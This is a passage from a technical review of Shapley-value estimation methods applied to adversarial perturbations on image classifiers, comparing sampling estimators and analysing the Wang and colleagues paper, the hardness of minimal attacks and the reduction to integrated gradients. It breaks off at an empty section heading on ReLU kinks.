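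KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to w(S), which favours very small and very large ones. With 64 players, about 21 percent of its samples contain 1 or 63 pixels. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) replaces these probabilities with leverage scores, a standard measure of how strongly each row of data can influence a regression. The leverage score of a coalition is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of its size. The paper's method, LeverageSHAP, therefore chooses every size from 1 to n − 1 equally often, and about 3 percent of its samples contain 1 or 63 pixels.

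Musco and Witter prove that a number of evaluations proportional to n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) is enough to find, with probability 1 − δ, a fit whose total squared error is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The squared error of the estimated Shapley values is then at most εγ times the sum of the squares of the true values, where γ measures how badly the best linear fit describes the game. In the three-pixel example, γ is about 29, because the Shapley values are nearly equal while the fit's individual predictions are off by up to 4 points. Guaranteeing a squared error of 1 percent would require an ε of about 0.0003. This doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of approximating each Shapley value to within a relative error, because the guarantee covers only the combined error, and a very small value can still be completely wrong.

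In experiments with 10n evaluations, Musco and Witter measured the squared error relative to the sum of the squared Shapley values. On a dataset about crime in American communities, this error averaged 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in the SHAP software library and 0.014 for LeverageSHAP. LeverageSHAP's overall error was therefore about 12 percent before squaring. Most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP came from pairing coalitions with their complements, which reduced LeverageSHAP's squared error by a factor of about four or more.

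### Correcting an approximate model

A linear fit describes some games poorly. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) allows any approximation f of the game z whose Shapley values are easy to compute, such as a sum of decision trees. By linearity, the Shapley values of z are those of f plus those of z − f, so the method computes the values of f exactly and estimates those of z − f from samples.

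The estimate for z − f uses every evaluated coalition for every pixel, counting it positively if the pixel is present and negatively if it is absent. Estimating z directly this way would be very noisy. For example, if all worths are near 100 and each pixel changes them by about 1, the noise depends on the 100 rather than the 1. Subtracting a good approximation f leaves only small differences, and the noise then depends on their size.

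If f is fitted to the same coalitions that are used to correct it, its errors on them understate its errors on other coalitions, and the estimate is biased. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the sampled coalitions into ten parts, fit f to nine of them and use the tenth for the correction. They repeat this for each part and average the results, which makes the estimates unbiased. If f is linear and the coalitions are not divided, the method is identical to LeverageSHAP.

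With k parts and at least k²n/(εδ) evaluations, the squared error is at most ε times a weighted sum of the squared differences between z and the worst of the fitted approximations, with probability 1 − δ. For ten parts, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, this is already 2,000n evaluations. The experiments used far fewer. At 40n evaluations, the average relative squared errors over eight datasets were:

| Method | Average relative squared error |
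|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| LeverageSHAP | 0.00046 |
| Regression adjustment with trees | 0.00014 |

For the datasets with 30 or more features, the model to be explained was a random forest, which may suit a tree-based approximation unusually well because it consists of decision trees. Boetius and colleagues criticize such tests more broadly, arguing that results on tree models and very small networks may not carry over to realistic ones.

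### Regression with interactions

In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) add terms to the regression for interactions among pairs or larger groups of players, then divide each term's coefficient equally among the players in it. They prove that the estimates converge to the exact Shapley values for any choice of terms. The number of terms is a serious limitation, since 64 players have 2,016 pairs and 3,136 players have about 4.9 million. The method needs more evaluations than terms, and the time to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of terms. But they also prove that KernelSHAP with paired coalitions returns exactly the same estimates as a regression with all pairs, so it gives the benefit of the pair terms without fitting them.

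OddSHAP, the method proposed in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, goes further by fitting only terms that affect the odd component. It fits decision trees to the sampled coalitions to find the most important interactions, then runs a regression with those terms. The paper compares it with ten other estimators at about 100 evaluations per player. The table gives some of the mean squared errors, in millionths, for two of the paper's games. In one, the players are 16 patches of a photograph and the model is a vision transformer, a type of neural network. In the other, the players are 30 features of a tree-based model for a cancer dataset.

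| Method | Vision transformer | Tree-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 120 | 110 |
| LeverageSHAP | 35 | 32 |
| Regression adjustment with trees | 10 | 300 |
| OddSHAP | 13 | 4.2 |
| Fractional factorial design | 530 | 0.64 |

The last method evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that groups of five or more players have no joint effects. It was the most accurate of the five methods on the tree-based model and the least accurate on the vision transformer. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this to interactions among larger groups of players, which are mostly negligible in the tree models but strong in deep networks. The assumption would be especially risky for adversarial perturbations if, as *Proving Common Mechanisms* reports, most of an attack's effect comes from interactions among many pixels. The largest game in the comparison had 101 players, so the comparison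 provides no direct evidence about perturbations with thousands of pixels.

### Learned estimators

All these methods start again for each image. *FastSHAP* (2021) instead trains a second network, the explainer, to output the Shapley values for any image in a single run. Training draws random coalitions and adjusts the explainer to minimise the weighted squared error of the KernelSHAP regression over many images, so it does not require known Shapley values.

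An explainer trained on ordinary images would not be suitable for the score game, where only the perturbation is removed. An explainer for this game would need both the image x and the perturbation d as input, and its training set would have to contain many attacked images. Training would require computing z(S) for random coalitions S for each image. The explainer would need retraining for a different classifier or division into players, and most likely for a different attack. Training one makes sense only for analysing a large number of attacks of the same kind.

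The faster estimates are also less accurate. In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) describe FastSHAP's errors as considerable and note that accurate sampling can take thousands of network runs per image. The two approaches could be combined by using the explainer's output as the linear approximation f in regression adjustment. Sampled coalitions would then correct its errors without bias.

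### Why interactions need more samples

An interaction is a difference between Shapley values, and it can be much smaller than the values themselves. Suppose two pixels have Shapley values of 0.10 and 0.12, and the merged pair has a value of 0.23. Their interaction is 0.23 − (0.10 + 0.12) = 0.01. If each of the three estimates has an independent standard error of 0.01, the individual values are accurate to about 10 percent, but the standard error of the interaction is 0.017, larger than the interaction itself. Reducing the standard error to 10 percent of the interaction would take 300 times as many samples.

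Estimating the interaction directly is better because errors common to the three values cancel. For a pair of pixels i and j, the method draws a random context S, choosing first its size and then its members, and runs the network four times to compute the joint effect Δ(i, j, S). Averaging these effects gives the Shapley interaction index. Multiplying each effect by 1 − 2(|S| + 1)/n before averaging gives the merging interaction.

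The multiplication can still make the merging interaction much noisier than the index. In the three-pixel example, the joint effect of A and C is 4 without B and 7 with B, so the index is 5.5 and a single random sample is off by 1.5. The merging interaction multiplies these effects by 1/3 and −1/3, which gives 4/3 and −7/3, and averages them to get −0.5. A single sample is off by about 1.8. For a standard error of 10 percent, the index needs about 8 random samples and the merging interaction about 1,340.

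Pairing again reduces the noise. If each context S is followed by the set of all pixels except i, j and those in S, the two multipliers are equal and opposite. A joint effect that is the same in every context then cancels exactly within each pair instead of only on average. The two contexts in the example form such a pair and give −0.5 immediately.

Finding components also requires estimates for many groups. Merging a group changes the players of the game, so the merged group's value needs its own samples. A 224 by 224 image has 3,025 two-by-two squares of neighbouring blocks. Taking 2,000 samples per square, with two network runs per sample, would require about 12 million runs.

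Noise can also create apparent interactions. When the true interaction is zero, the estimate is still positive or negative by chance, and taking its absolute value makes an error in either direction look like an interaction. If all 3,025 squares had no interaction and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the largest absolute estimate would typically be about 3.7 standard errors. The threshold for merging therefore has to be well above the sampling error of a single group, or some of the resulting components will be due to chance.

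## Using fewer players: super-pixels and image regions

Sampling requires steeply more network runs as the number of players grows, so grouping pixels into larger players saves computation. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 locations, each with three colour values. Grouping the locations into 4 by 4 blocks, called super-pixels, leaves 3,136 players, and an 8 by 8 grid of larger regions leaves only 64. Wang and colleagues use super-pixels to find perturbation components in the score game, and the 64 regions in the attack-cost game, where every coalition requires a new attack.

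### Block values and pixel values

A super-pixel joins a coalition as a whole, so the network receives either all 48 of its perturbation pixels or none. The super-pixels' Shapley values still add up to z(N) − z(∅), but a super-pixel's value can differ from the sum of its pixels' values, as seen earlier with the merging interaction.

Take the earlier game in which z rises by 1 only when all three of A, B and C are present, so that each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and add a fourth pixel, D, that has no effect. If the four pixels lie in a row, the block values depend on where the grid falls:

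| Blocks | Sums of pixel values | Block values |
|---|---|---|
| A and B; C and D | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| A; B and C; D | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

In the second grid, A alone receives as much credit as B and C together.

As with any merging of players, a block's share of a joint effect does not depend on how many of its pixels take part. If 100 pixels have a joint effect of 1, with 99 of them in one block and one in a neighbouring block, the pixels' Shapley values add up to 0.99 in the first block and 0.01 in the second, but the blocks themselves have values of 0.5 each.

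A block's Shapley value as a single player equals the sum of its pixels' Shapley values if pixels interact only in pairs. Otherwise the two can differ, and more sampling does not remove the difference because they are defined differently. A coarse grid also hides opposite effects. If one pixel always raises z by 3 and its neighbour always lowers it by 3, their block has a value of zero.

### Rerunning the attack for every coalition

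In the attack-cost game, a coalition S is a set of regions that the attacker is allowed to change. The attack searches for a small perturbation that is zero outside those regions and makes the network output the target category. The coalition's worth, cost(S), is the L2 or L-infinity norm of the perturbation the attack finds.

When a region is left out, the attacker can therefore compensate by changing other regions more, whereas in the score game the rest of the perturbation stays the same. A region matters if compensating for it requires much larger changes elsewhere. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the regions that matter are a bird's head and neck.

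Computing each coalition's worth now takes a whole attack instead of one run of the network. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, counts a forward and a backward pass as two queries and notes that some attacks need more than two per iteration. At two queries per iteration, an attack with 1,000 iterations takes 2,000 passes through the network. The 1,570 random orders in the earlier calculation for 64 players would require about 100,000 attacks, or 200 million passes. For 3,136 super-pixels, the corresponding number of passes is about 15 billion.

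### The border and the sign

The empty coalition needs special treatment because an attacker who can't change anything can't succeed. Wang and colleagues extend the image's width and height by a fraction β = 1/6 and define cost(∅) as the size of the perturbation needed when the attacker can change only this border. A 224 by 224 image becomes about 261 pixels wide, and the border makes up 27 percent of the extended image's area.

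The paper's formula lets other coalitions change only their own regions, but they should be able to change the border too. Otherwise, a coalition of one region that barely affects the network might allow no attack, and its cost would again be undefined.

A linear network with two categories shows how the game works. The smallest L2 perturbation confined to certain pixels is the target's deficit divided by the square root of the sum of those pixels' squared weights, provided that no pixel reaches 0 or 1. With two regions, A and B, and a deficit of 5.6, the costs might be:

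| Where the attacker can make changes | Sum of squared weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| border only | 1 | 5.6 |
| border and A | 16 | 1.4 |
| border and B | 49 | 0.8 |
| border, A and B | 64 | 0.7 |

Region A changes the cost by −4.2 if it joins first and by −0.1 if it joins after B, so its Shapley value is −2.15. B's value is −2.75, and the two values add up to 0.7 − 5.6 = −4.9. Useful regions therefore have negative values under the paper's formula, but the paper's colour maps show useful regions in red and use "negative" for regions that increase the cost. Reversing the sign of every cost makes the formula match the maps and gives A and B attributions of 2.15 and 2.75.

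Most of each attribution in the example comes from being the first region to join the border. Cost(∅) enters every region's attribution with the same weight, 1/n, so changing it alone shifts all attributions equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. But a different border also changes the costs of other coalitions. Wang and colleagues compare maps for several values of β and several grid sizes in their supplementary material. With the same β, different grids highlighted similar regions, such as a pigeon's belly. Changing β altered the perturbations and attributions slightly.

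If every cost were a true minimum, no region could have a negative attribution. Adding a region to a coalition cannot raise the minimum, because the attacker can leave the new region unchanged. Yet Wang and colleagues show regions with negative attributions in blue. If the border is available to every coalition, these values mean that some of the sampled costs were not minimal. The attack may have missed a smaller perturbation. It also minimises the perturbation's size plus a penalty for failure, and this total can be lower for a small perturbation that fails than for a larger one that succeeds.

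### Why the smallest perturbation is hard to find

For ReLU networks, even the worth of a single coalition is hard to compute. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear conditions on the input and output. Their reduction from 3-SAT uses one ReLU unit per clause, much like the earlier construction for the score game. The output counts the satisfied clauses, and the condition requires this count to equal the total number of clauses.

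The inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the proof also has to rule out intermediate values. For each input x, Katz and colleagues add the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is a small number, and require it to lie between 0 and ε. This requirement does not exclude intermediate values, because the expression is zero at x = ½. If all inputs are ½, the three entries of every clause add up to 1.5, and the network appears to satisfy any formula. Requiring the expression to equal ε would restrict each input to 0 or 1.

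Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and fixed flaws in the original proof. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an adversarial example exists, meaning an image within a given distance of the original that receives a different label. Their proof encodes a Boolean formula in a network. The original image has every entry equal to ½, and each entry may change by up to ½. An entry above ½ stands for "true" and any other for "false". The network gives the original image label 0, and gives any other image label 1 if and only if its entries satisfy the formula. An adversarial example therefore exists if and only if the formula has a solution. The result holds for L2 and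 L-infinity distances and for targeted attacks, when inputs are stored with limited precision.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that finding the perturbation with the highest loss, within fixed limits for each pixel, is also NP-hard for ReLU networks.

Computing the attributions exactly is also NP-hard, even if the number of regions is fixed at 64. Suppose we build a network that an attacker can fool either by a large change of known size to the border, or by a small change inside the image that solves a 3-SAT formula. If the formula has no solution, the regions don't reduce the size of the change needed, and all their attributions are zero. If it has one, the attributions add up to a positive reduction. Exact attributions would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution. In the score game, fixing the number of players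 removes the formal hardness, because 2^64 runs of the network is a constant, though far too many in practice.

Guaranteeing a good approximation can be hard too. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum L1 size of an adversarial perturbation within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of units in the network (for 10,000 units, ln n is about 9.2). The L1 size is the sum of the absolute values of the perturbation's entries. The theorem does not cover the L2 and L-infinity sizes in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

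### How close attacks come to the minimum

On small networks, ordinary attacks do much better than these worst cases. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared Carlini and Wagner's attack with an exact search on a network for handwritten digits with fewer than 100 hidden units. The comparison covered ten images with nine target labels each. For L-infinity, the exact search finished in 38 of the 90 cases, and the attack's perturbations were on average within about 12 percent of the smallest possible size. In many cases, however, the smallest possible perturbation was 30 or 40 percent smaller than the attack's, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum.

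Marro and Lombardi took the best result from seven methods, including both attacks that Wang and colleagues used. For networks with up to about 80,000 parameters, the L-infinity distances they found were on average 2 to 5 percent too large. These distances were also predictable, since a straight line relating them to the true distances explained more than 99 percent of the variation. ResNet-18, one of the networks that Wang and colleagues analysed, has more than 11 million parameters, so the errors there may be quite different.

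An error of a few percent in the minimum perturbation size can be large compared with the reduction from adding one region. In the linear example, adding A after B lowers the minimum size from 0.8 to 0.7. If the attack overestimates the second value by 12 percent, it returns 0.784, and the estimated reduction shrinks from 0.1 to 0.016. At 15 percent, the estimated reduction becomes negative. With 64 equally important regions and a negligible border, adding the last region to a linear network's coalition lowers the minimum L2 size by only 0.8 percent and the minimum L-infinity size by 1.6 percent.

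Errors do less harm when they are the same percentage for every coalition. If every coalition's value is 12 percent too high, every attribution is also 12 percent too high, and the ranking is unchanged. Carlini and colleagues found that when the attack did poorly for one target label, it often did poorly for other targets of the same image. Errors might be similarly correlated across coalitions, but their experiment did not restrict the attack to parts of an image.

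Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that implementations of the same attack could also give significantly different results. Many return the last perturbation they reach, and keeping the smallest successful one instead would improve the estimates of the minimum perturbation size. If an attack on a larger coalition returns a worse result than an attack on one of its subsets, the subset's perturbation can replace it. Adding players to a coalition would then never increase the estimated size, though other errors would remain.

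### Comparing L2 and L-infinity attacks

Wang and colleagues computed regional attributions for the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CelebA, Pascal VOC, a set of bird photographs and a set of dog photographs. For each image, they compared the map of 64 attributions for the L2 attack with the one for the L-infinity attack. They also compared the two attacks' maps of perturbation magnitude, which is the L2 norm of the perturbation within each region.

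Their measure of similarity is the intersection over union (IoU). For each region, one takes the smaller and the larger of the two maps' values, and then divides the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. Identical maps have an IoU of 1. Before this step, each map is rescaled so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1, a procedure called min-max normalisation. The table gives the average IoU over ten images, first for attributions and then for magnitudes:

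| Network | CelebA | Birds | Pascal VOC | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.53 | 0.74 / 0.58 | 0.74 / 0.57 |
| VGG-16 | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.47 | 0.74 / 0.49 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.76 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.55 |

The attributions overlapped more than the magnitudes in all twelve comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two attacks depend on similar regions even though their perturbations look different. The smallest gap in IoU was 0.08, for AlexNet on CelebA, while the magnitudes' IoU had a standard deviation of 0.15 across the ten images.

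A linear network would produce the same pattern. Its smallest L-infinity perturbation changes every pixel by the same amount, while its smallest L2 perturbation changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, so the magnitudes differ. But under both measures, perturbing a region reduces the size of the perturbation needed more if its pixels have larger weights, so the attributions tend to be similar.

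The supplementary material also compares these maps with pixel attributions from the score game. The important regions were similar in most examples, including a dog's head and a horse's body, but differed for a potted plant.

### Whether normalisation raises the overlap

Some rescaling is needed because L2 and L-infinity sizes are on different scales. Min-max normalisation also removes the equal contribution of cost(∅) to every region, which would otherwise make the maps look more alike. But this normalisation can raise the overlap when a few regions have unusually low values.

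If three regions have attributions of 0, 1 and 2 for one attack and 2, 1 and 0 for the other, the IoU after normalisation is 0.2, which reflects the opposite rankings. Adding a fourth region with an attribution of −6 for both attacks raises the IoU to 0.83, although the first three regions still have opposite rankings. This happens because normalisation moves the fourth region to 0 and the other three to between 0.75 and 1. The negative attributions in Wang and colleagues' maps could have this effect if they are large enough.

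Even unrelated maps can have a high IoU, depending on how their values are distributed. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the smaller of two random values averages 1/3 and the larger 2/3, so the expected IoU is about 0.5. It is about 0.6 for 64 values from a normal distribution, most of which lie near the middle after normalisation, and about 0.3 for an exponential distribution, which has many low values and a few high ones.

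The attributions' IoU of 0.68 to 0.76 is above all three levels, but it may be only slightly above chance if the attributions are roughly normally distributed. Differences in the shapes of the distributions, rather than better agreement about which regions matter, could also explain part of the gap between attributions and magnitudes. Randomly shuffling the regions of one map and recomputing the IoU would give the chance level for each comparison.

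## Splitting pixels and using gradients

Even with super-pixels, permutation sampling is slow because each network run helps to measure only one or two players. A gradient covers all players at once, but it describes only small changes, and applying a full perturbation pixel can be a large change. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each perturbation pixel into many small parts and use the gradient to estimate the effect of each part. This makes the computation feasible, but as the parts become smaller, the estimates approach integrated gradients instead of Shapley values, and for smooth scores the estimated interactions approach zero.

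### How the estimate works

Wang and colleagues split the entry d_i of pixel i into K equal sub-pixels of d_i/K and treat every sub-pixel as a player, so the game has nK players instead of n. If d_i is 0.06 and K is 3, a coalition with two of the pixel's three sub-pixels adds 0.04 to the image at that location. The estimate for pixel i takes four steps:

1. For each size s from 0 to nK − 1, draw T random coalitions of s sub-pixels that leave out one particular sub-pixel of i.
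2. Add each coalition to the original image and run the network forward and backward to get the gradient of z.
3. Multiply the gradient at pixel i by d_i/K. This approximates the change in z from adding the missing sub-pixel.
4. Average these products over all coalitions and sizes to get the sub-pixel's value, and multiply by K to get the pixel's value.

The two factors of K cancel, so the estimate is simply d_i times the average gradient at pixel i.

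The same method works for components. The k-th part of a component contains the k-th sub-pixel of every pixel in the component, and these sub-pixels join a coalition together. The estimated effect of the part is the sum of its sub-pixels' gradient products.

### Where the saving comes from

Wang and colleagues state that the computational complexity falls from O(2^n) for one pixel's exact Shapley value to O(nKT) for estimates of every pixel's value. Both figures are numbers of passes through the network and exclude the arithmetic inside each pass. With 3,136 super-pixels, K = 10 and T = 10, the method takes 313,600 passes.

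Sampling, rather than splitting, removes the exponential term, and permutation sampling avoids it too. The gradient provides more samples per pass, since n gradient passes give each pixel n samples, while n runs in permutation sampling give each pixel one. Splitting by itself increases the computation, because it multiplies the number of coalition sizes by K.

Sharing a pass among all pixels introduces a small error, which shrinks as K grows. The formula for pixel i needs a coalition that lacks one of i's sub-pixels, but a coalition of size nK − 1 lacks only one sub-pixel in total. Its gradient is therefore valid for only one pixel, but is used for all of them.

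Increasing T reduces sampling error, and increasing K reduces the error from approximating a change with a gradient. Treating the sub-pixels as separate players introduces another error, which increasing K and T does not remove.

### Why the sub-pixels' values need not add up to the pixel's value

Wang and colleagues justify the splitting by the symmetry property. All K sub-pixels of a pixel have the same effect on every coalition, so their Shapley values are equal, and multiplying one value by K gives their sum. In their supplement, Wang and colleagues prove that these values are equal and that the values of all sub-pixels in the image add up to z(N) − z(∅). Neither result implies that the values of one pixel's sub-pixels add up to that pixel's original Shapley value, because merging the sub-pixels into one player can change their total.

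The score z = a²b is a simple counterexample, where a and b are the fractions of two perturbation pixels applied. Without splitting, z rises from 0 to 1 only when both pixels are present, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. With K = 2, each pixel has two halves, which can join in six different patterns:

| Order of the halves | Total change from a's halves |
|---|---|
| a, a, b, b | 0 |
| a, b, a, b | 3/8 |
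| a, b, b, a | 3/4 |
| b, a, a, b | 1/2 |
| b, a, b, a | 7/8 |
| b, b, a, a | 1 |
| Average | 7/12 |

In the second row, for example, the second half of a raises a² from 1/4 to 1 while b is 1/2, so z rises by 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. Pixel a's value has increased from 1/2 to 7/12, and b's has fallen to 5/12.

The calculation extends to any K. When the j-th part of a joins, it raises a² by (2j − 1)/K², and on average a fraction j/(K + 1) of b is already present. Multiplying these and adding up the results for all K parts gives a value of

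2/3 − 1/(6K)

These figures use the exact change in z at each step. With the gradient instead, the average for a is 2/3 − 2/(3K), because the gradient at the start of a step underestimates how much a² will rise. The score is linear in b, so the gradient is exact for b.

| K | a, exact changes | a, gradients | b, either method | Sum with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
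| 2 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| limit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

The values computed with gradients add up to the full change in z only in the limit. The supplement proves efficiency for the exact Shapley values of the sub-pixels, before the gradient step.

### The limit is integrated gradients

The limit holds because, when K is large, nearly every coalition of a given size produces nearly the same image, x + td, where t is the proportion of all sub-pixels in the coalition. A random coalition of this size contains, on average, the same proportion t of each pixel's sub-pixels, with a standard deviation of about √(t(1 − t)/K). For t = 1/2, the standard deviation is 0.16 with K = 10 and 0.05 with K = 100. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) calls a coalition with exactly the proportion t of all players a "perfect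 sampling".

Averaging over all coalition sizes then amounts to averaging over t from 0 to 1. The estimate for pixel i becomes

IG(i) = d_i × ∫₀¹ ∂z/∂x_i (x + td) dt

This method is integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced to explain the outputs of neural networks. It corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to infinitely many small players. For a²b, the gradients at a = b = t are 2t² and t², and integrating them from 0 to 1 gives 2/3 and 1/3.

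Sundararajan and Najmi described this splitting before Wang and colleagues used it. They divide each input into m "micro features", apply the Shapley value to them, and note that the result tends to integrated gradients for smooth functions as m grows. They explain this geometrically. Adding whole pixels in random order moves the image along the edges of a cube whose corners are the coalitions. If the pixels are split into small parts, the image moves through a grid inside the cube instead, and the random paths concentrate around the diagonal as the grid becomes finer.

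Using gradients to compute the limit takes much less computation than using random coalitions. Sundararajan and colleagues add up the gradients at evenly spaced points on the straight line and report that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5 percent of the limit. That is at least a thousand times fewer than the 313,600 passes in the example above.

### When splitting makes no difference

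Integrated gradients and Shapley values are equal for some scores. Earlier work had shown this for sums of functions of single inputs and for multilinear functions, in which no input appears with a power above one. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) extends the result to any product in which the same function applies to every input, and to sums of such products. In the proof, the Shapley value divides the total change equally among the product's inputs by symmetry, and integrating the gradient gives the same shares.

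The score a²b² is of this kind because both pixels enter through the same function, and both methods give each pixel 1/2. In a²b the pixels enter through different functions, so the methods disagree. Hama and colleagues call the interactions covered by their result "still quite special", since swapping the inputs leaves them unchanged. Training an image classifier does not make its pixels interact in this way.

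The voting network from the earlier hardness proof shows how large the difference can be. Its score rises from 0 to 1 while the total number of votes rises from q − 1 to q, and every voter's gradient during that rise equals its number of votes. Along the straight line, all voters are present in the same proportion, so integrated gradients give each voter its share of the votes. For voters with 5, 3, 6 and 1 votes, the results are:

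| Voter | Shapley value, quota 9 | Shapley value, quota 11 | Integrated gradients, either quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | 1/5 |
| C | 5/12 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| D | 1/12 | 0 | 1/15 |

With a quota of 11, only A and C affect the outcome, but integrated gradients still give B and D a combined 4/15. The Shapley value is hard to compute because it can reveal whether some combination of voters falls exactly one vote short. Integrated gradients don't reveal this, so a fast method for computing them doesn't contradict the hardness results.

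### Which properties remain

Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients satisfy versions of the four properties that Wang and colleagues use to justify the Shapley value. Efficiency and linearity mean essentially the same thing as in the score game. The other two properties are weaker because their conditions concern the network's output for all inputs, including those with partly applied pixels, not just the worths of coalitions.

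- The dummy property now applies only if changing the pixel never changes the network's output. Voter B above is a dummy in the score game, but the network does respond to B when other voters are partly present, so B can receive a positive value.
- Symmetry now applies only if swapping the two pixels leaves the network's output unchanged for all inputs. In a²b, the pixels make the same difference to every coalition, but swapping them gives b²a, so they can receive different values.

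This was unavoidable because the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four properties for the score game itself. In their supplement, Wang and colleagues claim only linearity and efficiency for the approximation.

Sundararajan and Najmi identify another difference. The baseline Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity, which means if a function never decreases as an input rises, raising that input never lowers its attribution. Integrated gradients instead satisfy proportionality, which means each attribution is proportional to its input if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the reference is zero. For the cube of x₁ + x₂ with inputs 5 and 1, integrated gradients give 180 and 36, while the baseline Shapley values are 170 and 46.

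The minimum of two inputs shows what losing demand monotonicity means. With inputs 1 and 3, integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, while the Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Now lower the input of 3 to 0.9. It becomes the smaller one, and its attribution rises from 0 to 0.9. For a perturbation, this means that a stronger change at a pixel could reduce its attribution even if the change can only help the attack. (Sundararajan and Najmi give Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for the minimum of 5 and 1, but their own definition gives 1/2 for both.)

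Both papers also claim that only particular methods satisfy their properties. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that these claims rely on theorems about cost functions that never decrease, a property neural networks do not have in general. It restores the uniqueness results by also requiring that no input receives a negative attribution if the output can only rise on the way from the reference to the input. This affects the argument for choosing integrated gradients over other methods, but not the formula or the limit above.

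### Why the estimated interactions disappear

With integrated gradients, a merged group's value always equals the sum of its pixels' values. Merging the pixels of S doesn't change the straight line from x to x + d, because all pixels already move along it in the same proportion. By the chain rule, the rate at which z changes as the group moves is the sum of the rates for its pixels. Integrating both sides gives

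IG(S) = sum of IG(i) over all i in S

The merging interaction is therefore zero for every group, no matter how strongly its pixels interact. The method estimates φ'(S) and the individual values φ(i) from separate random coalitions, so when K is large, it takes the difference between two noisy estimates of the same number.

This happens even if the method estimates each individual pixel's value correctly. In the earlier game z = abc, all three pixels are necessary, and A and B have a merging interaction of −1/6. The score is multilinear, so each pixel has a value of 1/3 for every K. Merging A and B into one player with fraction m turns the score into m²c, which has the same form as a²b. With exact changes, the merged player's value is therefore 2/3 − 1/(6K). Subtracting 1/3 each for A and B leaves an interaction of −1/(6K), so splitting divides the true interaction by K.

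In the supplement, Wang and colleagues estimate the effect of one part of a component by summing the changes from adding each of its sub-pixels separately, instead of using the change from adding them all at once. This directly discards the sub-pixels' joint effects. For a smooth score, the difference between the two values is of order 1/K² for each part and so of order 1/K for the whole component.

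### What remains when K is finite

For any multilinear score, splitting with exact changes divides the merging interaction of a pair by exactly K. The gradient step adds another term. Moving two pixels forward together by 1/K produces a joint effect proportional to 1/K², which the gradient misses. Over K steps, the missing part adds up to 1/K times the average joint effect, and that average is the Shapley interaction index. The expected estimate for a pair is therefore

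(merging interaction − Shapley interaction index) / K

In the three-pixel example with the multilinear formula from earlier, K = 10 gives:

| Pair | True merging interaction | Estimate with exact changes | Estimate with gradients | Limit for large K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.6 | 0 |
| B and C | −0.5 | −0.05 | −0.2 | 0 |

The gradient error happens to make A and C stand out, as they do in the interaction index, but with the opposite sign. This depends on drawing coalitions that leave out part of the group. If the program reuses one coalition for every player, regardless of which sub-pixels it contains, most of this error also disappears when the image has many pixels.

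Wang and colleagues report the group size, block size and thresholds of their experiments, but neither the paper nor its supplement gives K or T. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of each interaction survived in the published results or how large the sampling noise was. Even if the estimates were small, the merging algorithm would have continued, because it sets its threshold so that a fixed share of the candidate groups exceeds it. Which groups exceeded it would then depend on the remainder of order 1/K and on noise.

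Another detail of the experiments can produce larger interactions. To get stable results, Wang and colleagues estimated each candidate group's value with the nearest component of every member always present. If that neighbour lies outside the group, the estimate follows a different line, which starts with the neighbour already applied. The difference between the group's estimated value and the sum of the individual values then may not shrink to zero as K grows.

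However, it mainly measures how the group interacts with its neighbour. In the three-pixel example, with C always present, applying A and B together raises z from −7 to 3. This change of 10 exceeds the sum of their individual values, 7, so the apparent interaction is 3. If instead z = ab and a third pixel has no effect, keeping that pixel present changes nothing. The apparent interaction is then zero, like the merging interaction calculated earlier, even though A and B depend on each other completely.

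### Kinks in ReLU networks

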